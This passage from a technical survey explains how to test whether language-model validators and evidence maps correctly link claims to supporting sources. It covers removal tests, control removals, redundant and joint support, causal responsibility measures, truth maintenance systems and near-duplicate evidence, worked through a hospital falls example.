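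Smaller studies have compared language-model judges directly with people. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses clinical claims with verbatim quotations as evidence, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses AttributionBench, a collection of generated statements with cited evidence.

| Study | Validator | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 claims with quotations | 91% and 89% (two annotators) |
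| Saeed and Razniewski | GPT-4.1 nano | 99 claims against Wikipedia | 88% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Several models | 102 claims from AI search | 80% to 90% (the stricter comparison of two) |
| *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 | 160 statements, 40 from each of four sources | 93% and 88% on short factual answers; 58% and 63% on ExpertQA |
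| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,742 sentences, each with one passage | 56% |

The judge and human annotators agree often when the evidence is a short quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the two annotators agreed on 91% of the pairs, so the judge agreed with a person about as often as a second person would have. Saeed and Razniewski's figure is probably slightly too high, because their annotator saw the judge's verdict first. When Thakur and colleagues showed assessors GPT-4o's grade in advance, on a further 4,165 sentences, agreement rose from 56% to 72%.

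The 56% agreement looks poor, especially since the totals for each grade imply about 34% by chance alone, but the human labels were doubtful. Another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements without seeing either grade. On those from the first set, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked full support where the passage had none, perhaps because they already knew the subject. GPT-4o also made errors, such as overlooking the end of a long sentence.

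For research reports, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers and a language-model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Agreement rose to 75% when the study excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret, so clearer claims would help, as would better validators.

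*Verified Misguidance* (2026) found closer agreement between a model and people. It compared GPT-4o mini's judgments about citations with the majority vote of three people, using 200 examples for each of five kinds of judgment. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.79 and 0.88. A majority vote removes individual mistakes, which may explain part of the difference from the studies with single annotators.

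A second model is a weaker check than it seems. On the AttributionBench statements, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). A validator that ranks systems well also may not judge single claims well. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS 120B ranked competing systems in much the same order as human assessors did, but its scores on individual questions varied more. Averaging partly cancels its errors, but an evidence map needs a verdict on each claim. Anyone who relies on a validator should therefore label a sample of claims from their own reports by hand and measure both kinds of error.

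### Support is not truth

Even a perfect validator would not show that a claim is true. If nurses recorded a smaller share of the falls later in the trial, s1 would be wrong, and the claim would be false even though s1 supports it. Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) therefore ask two separate questions in *CryptoAnalystBench*, a test of AI cryptocurrency analysts: whether the cited evidence supports the claim, and whether that source was the right one to rely on when sources conflict. Rashkin and colleagues also left source quality to other methods.

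A true claim can also lack support, as the falls claim would if the map linked it only to s4. Many of the claims that Saeed and Razniewski's judge could not find in Wikipedia are also true but unsupported.

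## The removal test defined

A removal test compares the validator's verdicts on the same claim with and without some of the evidence. It has three versions, which differ in what evidence they remove.

Let V(c, S) be the validator's verdict on claim c given the set of segments S. L is the set of segments that the map links to c, and E is the whole evidence pool. The support check is V(c, L).

In the falls example, c is "Falls dropped by 18% among patients over 75". A good map has L = {s1, s2}, where s1 gives the two fall rates and s2 gives the patients' ages. The pool also contains s4, the sentence about six hospitals, so E = {s1, s2, s4}. The press release, s3, is not in the pool yet.

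### Three versions of the test

The *remove-one test*, written V(c, L without s), removes a single linked segment. Removing s1 leaves the validator with the ages but no falls, and removing s2 leaves it with the falls but no ages, so the verdict should change to "not enough information" both times. If it stays "supported" without s2, the validator is probably not checking age strictly enough. If the map had also linked s4, the verdict should stay "supported" without it, and a reviewer could delete that link.

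The *remove-linked test* removes only the linked segments from the pool (V(c, E without L)). Here that leaves s4, which has no bearing on falls, so the validator should return "not enough information". A verdict of "supported" would mean that it had found evidence elsewhere in the pool or used memorised knowledge, and in this case memorised knowledge would be the more likely explanation. The fair comparison is with V(c, E) rather than V(c, L), because the two inputs then differ only in the linked segments.

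Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) run a multi-round version of this test in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. The validator identifies the sentences its verdict is based on, software removes them, and the validator judges the claim again from the remaining text, up to four more times. Because the validator chooses the sentences itself, this procedure tests the validator but not the links in a map of claims to evidence.

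The *no-evidence test* gives the validator only the claim, written V(c, ∅), where ∅ is the empty set. A verdict of "supported" can then come only from memorised knowledge or from the wording of the claim. L doesn't appear in the formula, so the result doesn't depend on which sources the map links to the claim. The test is still a useful screen, because a validator that approves a claim with no evidence will probably approve it with bad evidence too.

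| Test | Validator receives | Expected verdict | What "supported" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | s1, s2 | Supported | The claim goes on to the removal test |
| Remove-one (s1) | s2 | Not enough information | The verdict didn't depend on the fall rates |
| Remove-one (s2) | s1 | Not enough information | The verdict didn't depend on the ages |
| Remove-linked | s4 | Not enough information | Other evidence in the pool, or memory |
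| No-evidence | Nothing | Not enough information | Memory, or the claim's wording |

A change to "refuted" after s1 and s2 are removed is not a clean pass, because nothing in s4 contradicts the claim and the verdict would be a guess. Deng and colleagues found that direct switches between "supported" and "refuted" were rare, averaging under 3% for every model and dataset they tested.

A verdict of "not enough information" can also have more than one cause. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that the model may have withheld judgment, or a rule in the surrounding software may have overridden it. Many programs automatically reject a claim whose evidence field is empty. Under such a rule, every claim passes the no-evidence test before any model reads it, so the record should state which component produced the verdict.

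The result also holds only for the pool that was tested. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) makes this point about a similar test for the long-term memory of AI agents. A model judges whether one stored statement would still hold if another were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The dependence is "strict" if the first statement would no longer hold, "weak" if it would lose some support but still hold, and "none" if the two are merely related. A statement with a "strict" dependence could still gain other support later. In the falls example, adding the press release to the pool would make V(c, E without L) "supported", although nothing would be wrong with the links to s1 and s2. A stored test result should therefore include the version of the pool.

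### Where to remove the evidence

All three versions remove segments from the validator's input. They test the validator and the link, and the writer model plays no part.

An auditor can instead test reliance by removing s1 and s2 from the writer model's context, the text it was given when it wrote the report, and checking whether it still writes the sentence. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls sources *contributive* if they cause a model to write a statement and *corroborative* if they support it. A source can be one without being the other. If the writer model misread s1 and wrote "Falls dropped to 50", removing s1 would probably prevent the sentence, so s1 contributed to a statement it doesn't support. If the model wrote the correct sentence from memory, s1 supports the sentence but didn't contribute to it.

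*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) draws a related distinction for knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts that an agent extracts from documents. Choudhary deletes some sources and asks the model that built the graph whether it would still reach its earlier conclusions from the rest. A conclusion that survives is "live", but it may not be "grounded", because the model can supply the missing facts from memory. An auditor who removes a document from the writer model's context and gets the same sentence back therefore can't assume that another document supports it.

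The third place is the stored record. Someone deletes a segment or a link from the database and runs the software that prepares the report. The software should then withhold the claim. This tests the software and may not involve a language model. In Choudhary's system, each conclusion is stored with one or more sets of evidence, each supposedly sufficient on its own. When a source is withdrawn, a program keeps the conclusion if at least one set is intact. This took at most 21 milliseconds on a graph of 24,381 items.

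But the answer depends on the accuracy of the records, which the model had written itself. Choudhary checked them by asking the model again without the deleted evidence. For decisions that two names referred to the same thing, the records matched the model's new answers 68% of the time in one set of deletions and 85% in another. For summaries, they matched only 33% and 36%.

One claim can give a different result in each place without contradiction. Suppose the writer model wrote the falls sentence from memory, the map links it to s1 and s2, and the publishing program reuses old verdicts without checking them. Removing the segments from the validator's input changes the verdict, so the links are good. Removing them from the writer model's context doesn't change the sentence, because the model didn't rely on them. Deleting them from the database doesn't change the published report, so the software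 needs fixing.

### ERASER and ALCE

Researchers were removing evidence to test models well before AI research reports existed. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark for models that classify text and mark the passages behind their decision, known as rationales. A rationale can look convincing to a person even if it had no influence on the model. The benchmark therefore includes two scores that depend on the model's behaviour. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer after reading the full text x, and let r be the rationale:

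comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a validator gives "supported" a probability of 0.90 with s1, s2 and s4, 0.15 with s4 alone, and 0.88 with s1 and s2 alone. For the rationale {s1, s2}, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. Both results are good, because a useful rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness means that the validator was more confident without the rationale.

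Removing a source can change the probability without changing the verdict. If removing s2 lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, a program with a threshold of 0.5 still returns "supported", but the drop shows that the ages in s2 contributed to the support.

DeYoung and colleagues also removed words at random, as a baseline for the effect of removing any words. On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, they removed between 1% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. Removing random words lowered the model's confidence by 0.034, and removing the words ranked highest by its internal attention weights lowered it by 0.037. Without the baseline, 0.037 might have looked like a small but real effect. Removing words chosen by LIME, a method that tests many altered copies of the text, lowered confidence by 0.212.

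Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply the same pair of ideas to a writer model's citations. Let p(r | C) be the probability that the model writes statement r given its full context C, and let L be the sentences it cites:

probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without L)

probability hold = log p(r | L) − log p(r | C)

Adding the two cancels the log p(r | C) terms. The total is the statement's log probability given only the cited sentences, minus its log probability given everything except them. A high total is evidence that the model relied on the cited sentences, but it doesn't show that they support the statement.

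The closest ancestor of the remove-one test is in ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced. ALCE's *citation recall* is a support check: a statement scores 1 if its cited passages together support it, and 0 otherwise. *Citation precision* looks for citations that add nothing. Let φ(S, c) be 1 if the passages S support statement c and 0 if they don't, and let C now be the set of passages the statement cites. A cited passage s is "irrelevant" if both of these conditions hold:

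(a) φ({s}, c) = 0

(b) φ(C without s, c) = 1

A cited passage is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement just as well without it. A citation scores 1 for precision if the statement has a recall of 1 and the passage is not irrelevant.

If the falls claim cites s1, s2 and s4, its recall is 1. s4 is irrelevant because it doesn't support the claim alone, and the other two sources still support the claim without it. s1 doesn't support the claim alone either, but it is relevant because s2 and s4 can't support the claim without it. Condition (a) protects redundant sources, which Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalise because people often cite several sources to make an important claim more credible.

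This protection fails if the claim cites s1, s2 and the press release. s1 alone still does not fully support the claim, and the press release supplies the missing support when s1 is removed. ALCE would then label s1 irrelevant, although it contains the trial's own figures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with partial support, and it shows in their comparison with human annotators. ALCE flagged 75.6% of the citations that the annotators considered irrelevant, but they agreed with only 66.1% of its flags. The measure is still in use, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends it to sources that include media other than text.

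### Controls

Removing even a sentence unrelated to the claim can change a validator's verdict. Control removals measure how often this happens. In the falls example, the control removal is V(c, E without s4), which should still be "supported". A good control segment comes from the same document as the linked segments and is about as long. Someone should also confirm that it has no bearing on the claim. For example, s4 would be a poor control if the claim mentioned "the six-hospital trial".

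Suppose a report has 200 claims that passed the support check. Removing the linked segments changes the verdict on 150 of them, or 75%. Control removals, which take out other text, change the verdict on 12, or 6%. The difference of 69 percentage points estimates how much more often the verdict changes when the linked evidence is removed than when other text is. If the control figure had been 60%, the same 75% would have been very weak evidence that the verdicts depended on the linked segments in particular.

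The two totals hide which claims are in doubt, so it helps to compare the results claim by claim. The breakdown might look like this:

| | Control removal changes the verdict | Control removal doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Removing linked segments changes the verdict | 9 | 141 |
| Removing linked segments doesn't | 3 | 47 |

The 141 claims passed the test cleanly. The verdicts on the 9 changed no matter what was removed, so they are unstable and the test provides no evidence about those claims' links. The other 50 need further checking, because their verdicts may have come from memory or from other evidence. With this breakdown, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 62 to 76 points.

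A validator can also return different verdicts on the same input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Rerunning the validator on the unedited input measures this variation. If a rerun of the 200 claims changes 4 verdicts, chance probably explains about a third of the 12 changes in the control removals.

Random variation can be large enough to hide the effect of a removal. Choudhary built a knowledge graph twice from the same 300 documents, and the two graphs differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out 61 retracted documents changed only 6,248, so comparing one graph with another would have revealed almost nothing about the retracted documents. A validator that chooses among three verdicts should vary far less than a program that writes a whole graph, but the remedy for both is to repeat the test. Choudhary asked the model five times whether each conclusion affected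 by a deletion survived. He counted the conclusion as surviving if at least four answers were yes, as lost if at most one was, and as undecided otherwise.

Replacement also avoids another weakness of deletion, the visible gap it leaves. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes small classifiers that learned "not enough information" from examples in which a placeholder replaced the evidence. They recognised every placeholder in the test, but when one of them received 54 real passages that were related to the claim without settling it, it never returned "not enough information". Such a validator would score perfectly on the no-evidence test but would probably approve the falls claim based on s4.

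A tester can therefore replace s1 with a near miss, such as a sentence without figures about falls among over-75s in a different trial. The verdict should then be "not enough information". Someone has to check the near misses. Annotators who examined 250 candidates for Qiu and colleagues rejected 10.8%, including some that did support or refute the claim.

The replacement can also be a false version of the original. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) describes an edit that changes one fact in a passage, keeps the passage's title and identifier, and updates any later mention of that fact. If s1 were edited to read "from 50 to 46", the drop would be 8% and the verdict should be "refuted". A validator that still returned "supported" would not be using the number.

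Replacement also has a drawback. Any new word might change the verdict by itself, so the tester can't be sure that removing the old one was responsible. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) uses deletion for this reason. The two methods fail in different ways, so a change in verdict under both is more convincing than a change under only one.

Edits that should not change the answer are also useful. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tests whether a model keeps its answer when the evidence is paraphrased or an irrelevant passage is added, and whether it withdraws the answer when the evidence is removed. In one example, the evidence says that Mara Lin founded a museum and gives her birthplace. If the birthplace passage is deleted, the model should still name the founder but say it can't tell where she was born. A model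 that withdrew both facts would be reacting to the presence of an edit rather than to the loss of that passage.

### Damage to the neighbouring text

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. Suppose a source reads: "Nurses on the trial wards used bed alarms. Nurses on the other wards did not. They recorded 41 falls per 1,000 patient-days." That rate is for the wards without alarms. If the middle sentence is removed, "they" refers to the nurses on the trial wards.

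The map might link all three sentences to the claim that wards without alarms recorded 41 falls per 1,000 patient-days. When a remove-one test deletes the middle sentence, the validator should stop approving the claim, which looks like a pass. But the remaining text attributes the 41 falls to wards with alarms, so the validator has reacted to a new error as well as to missing evidence. The deletion also makes the claim that wards *with* alarms recorded 41 falls look supported, although the original text doesn't support it. Such damage probably explains some of the changes that control removals cause.

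Atanasova and colleagues limit the damage by deleting only whole sentences or optional parts of sentences, such as a date or an adjective. They also keep the title of the Wikipedia page in front of the evidence, so that a pronoun for the page's subject still has something to refer to. This wouldn't help with the nurses, who aren't the subject of a page. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text but mention a placeholder as an alternative. A placeholder would show that a sentence was missing before "they", but the classifiers in Qiu and colleagues' study learned to recognise that same cue.

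A better remedy is to replace the pronouns before the test, so that the last sentence begins "The nurses on the other wards recorded". The map should also keep the original wording, since the rewritten sentence no longer matches the source word for word. The support check should be run again on the rewritten text, in case the rewriting changed the verdict.

### From a failed validation to a real link

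People who use a removal test usually want to conclude that a link is real, meaning that the segment supports the claim. The argument has four premises:

1. The validator approved the claim when it had the linked segments.
2. The edit took away the evidence in those segments and changed nothing else.
3. The validator then stopped approving the claim because of the edit.
4. A validator that stops approving a claim for this reason has lost something that supported it.

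Even the observation that the validator approved the claim can be wrong, because a single "supported" verdict may be due to chance, or the program may have reused a verdict on an earlier version of the claim. Running the support check several times on the exact text under test largely prevents both errors.

The assumption that the edit was clean is harder to defend. An edit can damage neighbouring text, as with the nurses, or leave a copy of the evidence in a caption or another document. Atanasova and colleagues had annotators examine 3,000 cases in which software had deleted part of the evidence. In 775 of them, the remaining text was still enough to judge the claim, usually because the deleted part was irrelevant and sometimes because the remaining text repeated it. The researchers selected the cases by how three models responded, so the proportion may not hold for deletions in general,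 but the result shows that a deletion can miss the evidence that matters.

Chance or a software fault, rather than the edit, may also have caused the change. During Choudhary's study, a usage-limit notice was saved as the model's answer, and the program reused it for 1,123 prompts. A program that treats every answer other than "supported" as a failed validation would count such notices as passes of the removal test. Control removals and reruns will expose a fault that affects everything but may miss an intermittent one, so the software should also reject any output that isn't one of the three verdicts.

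When these problems are under control, a changed verdict is good evidence that the missing text mattered. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, all three models switched to "not enough information" in 1,000 cases, and annotators agreed with 972 of the switches. An unchanged verdict was much less informative. In another 1,000 cases, all three models kept their verdict, but annotators found that the evidence had become insufficient in 430. These models were small by today's standards, so the rates may differ for current ones.

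Those figures don't support the last premise, because the researchers started from evidence that people had already judged adequate. The evidence in a map may be inadequate, since a validator may approve a claim because a segment repeats its wording. Suppose the falls claim is linked only to this sentence: "The trial will examine whether falls dropped by 18% among patients over 75." A careless validator approves the claim when given the sentence and rejects it when the sentence is removed. The link passes the test and control removals change nothing, but the sentence doesn't support the claim, because it describes what the trial will examine and reports no result.

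This is the most serious objection, and removing more sources can't answer it. The test shows that the approval depended on the segment, but the support check has to determine whether the approval was right. A removal test can catch approvals that came from memory, but not those that came from misreading the evidence. Someone has to read the segments to find those. In the invented report, a reviewer might read the segments for 50 of the 141 clean passes. If 5 of the 50 didn't support their claims, about 14 of the 141 links would probably be bad despite passing the test.

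## Claims that rest on several sources

A sound link can fail a removal test when the pool contains other support for the claim. In the falls example, if the pool also contains the press release (s3), a good validator will still find "Falls dropped by 18% among patients over 75" in s3 after a tester removes s1. The link to s1 then looks bad, although s1 is good evidence and the validator made no mistake.

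### Joint and redundant support

s1 and s2 give the claim *joint support*, because they support it together and neither does so alone. Adding the press release makes the support *redundant*, meaning that two or more separate sets of segments are each enough.

A *minimal sufficient set* is a group of segments that supports the claim but would stop supporting it if any member were missing. A *minimal breaking set* is a group whose removal from the pool leaves the claim unsupported, with no member that the tester could have left in place. Here are the possible removals:

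| Removed | Left in the pool | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | s1, s2, s3, s4 | Supported |
| s1 | s2, s3, s4 | Supported |
| s2 | s1, s3, s4 | Supported |
| s3 | s1, s2, s4 | Supported |
| s1 and s2 | s3, s4 | Supported |
| s1 and s3 | s2, s4 | Not enough information |
| s2 and s3 | s1, s4 | Not enough information |
| s1, s2 and s3 | s4 | Not enough information |

The minimal sufficient sets are {s1, s2} and {s3}. The pair {s2, s3} also supports the claim, but it isn't minimal, because s3 doesn't need s2. The pool therefore supports the claim whenever it contains

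(s1 and s2) or s3.

This fails only when s3 and at least one of s1 and s2 are missing. The minimal breaking sets are therefore {s1, s3} and {s2, s3}. In general, a breaking set must include at least one segment from every minimal sufficient set, since any sufficient set left whole would still support the claim.

This reasoning assumes that adding a segment never reduces support for a claim. A correction notice that withdrew the trial's figures would violate this assumption, so a tester should handle contradicting segments separately.

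The remove-linked test works for claims with redundant support only if the map is complete. If the map links all three segments, the test removes them all and the verdict changes.

A plain list of links ("s1, s2, s3") doesn't tell a reader whether the claim needs all of them or any one of them. It is better to store each group of sources that is enough to support the claim. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, propose this for personal assistants. In their invented example, a hospital slip, a bank transfer and a family chat together show that a patient was the user's mother, though no single record does. Their design, which they have not yet built, stores a set of records behind each fact instead of a single pointer. Grouping would also stop ALCE's precision rule from wrongly labelling s1 irrelevant, because s1 belongs to a sufficient group, {s1, s2}.

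### Overdetermination

A remove-one test applies the usual legal test for causation to evidence. Under that "but-for" test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. If any one of them had not fired, the victim would still have died, so the test implies that none of them caused the death. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. A remove-one test fails in the same way when several sources are each enough to support a claim.

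In the best-known reply, *Causes and Explanations* (2008), Halpern and Pearl count something as a cause if the effect would depend on it under some *contingency*, meaning a supposed change to the other circumstances, even if the effect doesn't depend on it in the actual situation. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. As *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains, the fire depends on the lightning if the arsonist drops no match, and on the match if no lightning strikes, so both count as causes. Similarly, the verdict on the falls claim depends on s1 if s3 is missing, so a tester who removes s3 first and then s1 will see the verdict change.

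These definitions have to rule out some contingencies, however. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. If every contingency were allowed, Billy's throw would count as a cause, because the bottle depends on it when Suzy doesn't throw. Most of the technical detail in these definitions is there to exclude events like Billy's throw. An auditor faces a similar problem when asking which source a writer model used, since the model may have copied the press release without using s1. The problem doesn't arise for support, because s1 and s2 support the claim whether or not anyone read s3 first.

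Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it allows other facts to be held as they were but not changed. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) notes that under this version, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause of the overdetermined fire by itself, and the cause is the two together. For the falls claim, the stricter definition identifies {s1, s3} and {s2, s3}, the minimal breaking sets, as causes, while the earlier one identifies s1, s2 and s3 individually.

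Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is the right one. Both are useful in an evidence map. A reviewer deciding whether to keep the link to s1 needs to know whether s1 matters under any contingency. Someone who wants to know which losses would leave the claim unsupported needs the breaking sets.

### Measuring responsibility

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, turn the idea of contingencies into a score for database entries. An entry is decisive if removing it changes the answer to a query. Its responsibility is

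1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other entries that someone must remove before this one becomes decisive. An entry that never becomes decisive scores 0.

In the falls example, s1 becomes decisive once s3 is removed, so k is 1 and s1 scores 1/2. The same is true of s2. Source s3 becomes decisive once either s1 or s2 is removed, so it also scores 1/2. Source s4 scores 0. Before the press release was added to the pool, s1 and s2 were already decisive and scored 1 each.

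*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the measure with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive and scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

Meliou and colleagues' main example is a search of a film database for the genres of films directed by someone named Burton. The user has Tim Burton in mind and is surprised to find musicals in the results. Three Burtons in the database directed musicals. Tim directed one, David two and Humphrey three. Tim's *Sweeney Todd* becomes decisive after two removals, David and Humphrey, so it scores 1/3. Humphrey's *Manon Lescaut* needs four, because his two other musicals must go as well as Tim and David, so it scores 1/5. The three directors' own entries also score 1/3, so they appear at the top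 of the ranking, where the user can see that the search was ambiguous.

For this kind of query, Meliou and colleagues prove that an entry scores above 0 exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. We can apply the same criterion to links, keeping a link if its segment belongs to such a set.

Responsibility measures how much the verdict depends on a segment, so strong evidence can have a low score. If ten newspapers reprinted the press release and all ten articles joined the pool, a tester would have to remove eleven segments before s1 became decisive. Its score would fall to 1/12, even though the trial's figures would be as good as before. The press release also scores the same as s1, although s1 is closer to the data. Source quality therefore needs a separate judgment.

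The score also depends on which text the tester chooses to make removable. Meliou and colleagues divide a database into entries under test and a fixed background. Suppose the software always shows the validator the trial report's title, which mentions patients over 75. Then s1 is enough without s2, and s2's score drops to 0. The test record should therefore list the text that was never removed.

### Truth maintenance systems

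Programs kept track of sets of reasons long before language models existed. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, which works alongside a problem-solving program. Each time that program draws a conclusion, it sends the system a *justification*, a record of the beliefs from which the conclusion follows. A conclusion can have several justifications. The system marks it "in" as long as every belief in at least one justification is "in", and "out" otherwise. When someone withdraws a fact, the system withdraws only the conclusions that have lost their last justification.

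The falls claim would have two justifications, {s1, s2} and {s3}. If someone withdraws s1, the claim stays "in" because s3, the press release, still justifies it. If someone then withdraws s3, the claim goes "out". If someone restores s1, the claim comes back "in" without anyone rereading the sources. A justification in Doyle's system can also require that some belief be absent. To handle the correction notice, s1 and s2 would justify the claim only if no correction is "in".

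In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that stores each conclusion with its minimal sufficient sets, the minimal sets of assumptions from which it follows. The program can then check the list to see whether a conclusion would still hold without s1 and s3, without withdrawing anything. However, the lists can become extremely long.

These systems also guard against circular support. Suppose a newspaper cites the press release for the 18%, and a revised press release then cites the newspaper. If each counts as a justification for the other, a naive program will keep both after the trial report is removed. Doyle's system accepts a belief only if its chain of justifications ends in something that doesn't depend on that belief.

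Choudhary's knowledge graph works on much the same principle, keeping a conclusion while at least one of its sets of evidence is intact. The main difference is where the justifications come from. In Doyle's time, a problem-solving program applied explicit rules and could record exactly which beliefs each rule had used. In an evidence map, a language model often proposes the links, and Choudhary's checks showed that it can be wrong. Removal tests can check these links before software relies on them.

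### How often single removals mislead

Long documents often contain redundant support because they repeat their main figures in summaries, charts and tables. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a polling report in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in earlier elections. Pages 7 and 34 each give the figure in a chart and a sentence, but a well-known benchmark lists only the chart on page 7 as evidence.

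The researchers looked for such copies in 154 of the benchmark's questions and found at least one copy outside the listed evidence for 19.5% of the questions. In a larger sample, the rate was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides. A language model searched for the copies, and two human reviewers found that it missed some. Correcting for this would raise the overall rate to about 30–33%, although the correction is based on only 15 questions.

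Yuan and colleagues then covered parts of the documents and asked four models the questions again. For each model, they used 25 to 32 facts that had copies and that the model had originally answered correctly. After they covered the listed evidence, 76–94% of the answers were still correct. After they covered every copy they knew of, only 20–53% were. Depending on the model, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct after the smaller removal but not after the larger one, so testing a single location would have missed that these answers depended on the document. Covering random lines of the same total size changed only 4–10% of answers. The models were answering questions rather than validating claims, but copies would keep a validator's verdict from changing in the same way.

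The study also considers EVICT, a published method that covers the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. If one model had cited the listed evidence, this rule would have withheld 86% of its correct answers about facts with copies. An evidence map would make the same mistake if it automatically rejected every claim whose verdict stayed the same after a source was removed, and it would do the most harm to the best-supported claims.

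In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) took 51 questions written to need two Wikipedia articles and removed each relevant passage separately, then both together. They scored the answers by their overlap with the correct wording, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing one passage lowered the average score by 0.205 or 0.186, depending on which was removed, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. For seven questions, removing either passage alone did not lower the score, but removing both did. One question required the model to identify a book series, which it could do from either the article on the series or the article on one of its volumes.

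By the definitions above, these passages are redundant, since the model could answer with either one, perhaps with some help from memory. Jain and Vedam call them complementary. The averages make the effect look larger than it was, because in about four-fifths of the questions, removing both passages did no more harm than the worse of the two single removals. Removing one passage at a time is therefore a reasonable first test, but it misses too much to be the only one.

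### Searching for leftover support

A pool of n segments has n possible single removals but 2ⁿ possible subsets. For one claim, four segments give 16 subsets and twenty give 1,048,576.

A tester can avoid most of these runs by searching for minimal sufficient sets. The tester starts with the whole pool and removes one segment at a time, putting a segment back only if the verdict is no longer "supported" without it. The segments that remain form a minimal sufficient set. In the falls example, the verdict is still "supported" after s1 and then s2 are removed. Removing s3 changes the verdict, so the tester puts s3 back. Removing s4 doesn't change it, so the first set is {s3}.

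The next step is to remove s3 from the pool and run the validator again. The verdict is "supported", so the remaining segments contain another supporting set, and the same steps find {s1, s2}. There are two ways to remove one member of each set, which are to remove s1 and s3 or to remove s2 and s3. The verdict changes both times, which shows that the pool contains no third set. In a pool of 20 segments with the same two sets, the search would take about 43 runs, roughly 20 for each set and a few checks. One wrong verdict can lead the search to the wrong sets, so the last few runs are worth repeating.

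Most claims need even less work. The tester can remove a whole group of segments in one run, and search further only if the verdict stays the same. The group should contain the linked segments and any near-duplicates, such as a sentence in the abstract that repeats s1. Control removals then have to be just as large, because removing more text is more likely to disturb the validator.

Software can find many of the near-duplicates. In Yuan and colleagues' method, a model extracts the fact in the evidence being tested, along with key strings such as the figure. A search program then finds other passages that contain a key string or share enough words with the fact. The model judges whether each passage establishes the same fact by itself, and the software covers those that do. For three models, this lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%. Using the researchers' own list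 of copies lowered it to 20–24%. Covering the same amount of unrelated text made little difference.

The judging step is important because a figure such as "41%" can appear in a document many times with different meanings. Only a quarter of the pages that matched a key string held a real copy. In the falls example, a search for "41" might remove a ward number or a patient's age, which would damage the document for no reason. The method also misses copies. Measured against the reference list as corrected by a reviewer, it found 55% of the pages that held one. A verdict that survives an automatic search may rest on a passage that the search missed, so someone should read the remaining text before concluding that the validator is wrong.

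### Copies that only look independent

Two sufficient sets make a claim safer than one only if their errors are independent, so that one set could still support the claim if the other turned out to be wrong. The hospital's press office probably took the 18% from the trial report. If it did, and the nurses miscounted the falls, s1 and s3 are both wrong, and the press release doesn't protect the claim against that mistake.

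Replacing each segment with its origin makes this visible. Segments s1, s2 and s3 all come from the same trial, T, so "(s1 and s2) or s3" becomes "(T and T) or T", which simplifies to T. The claim is still supported if any one segment is removed, but not if T is removed. T therefore has a responsibility of 1, although each of its segments has a responsibility of 1/2.

A removal test can't detect whether sources share an origin, because it shows only that the validator can reach the same verdict from different text. The validator is unlikely to detect it either. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites earlier work in which models given conflicting passages relied mainly on each passage's relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility, such as the source. Someone therefore has to trace where the information came from, which is easy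 when, for example, a press release names the trial it describes. If two documents contain the same error, such as a misprinted figure, that is strong evidence that one copied the other or that both copied a third.

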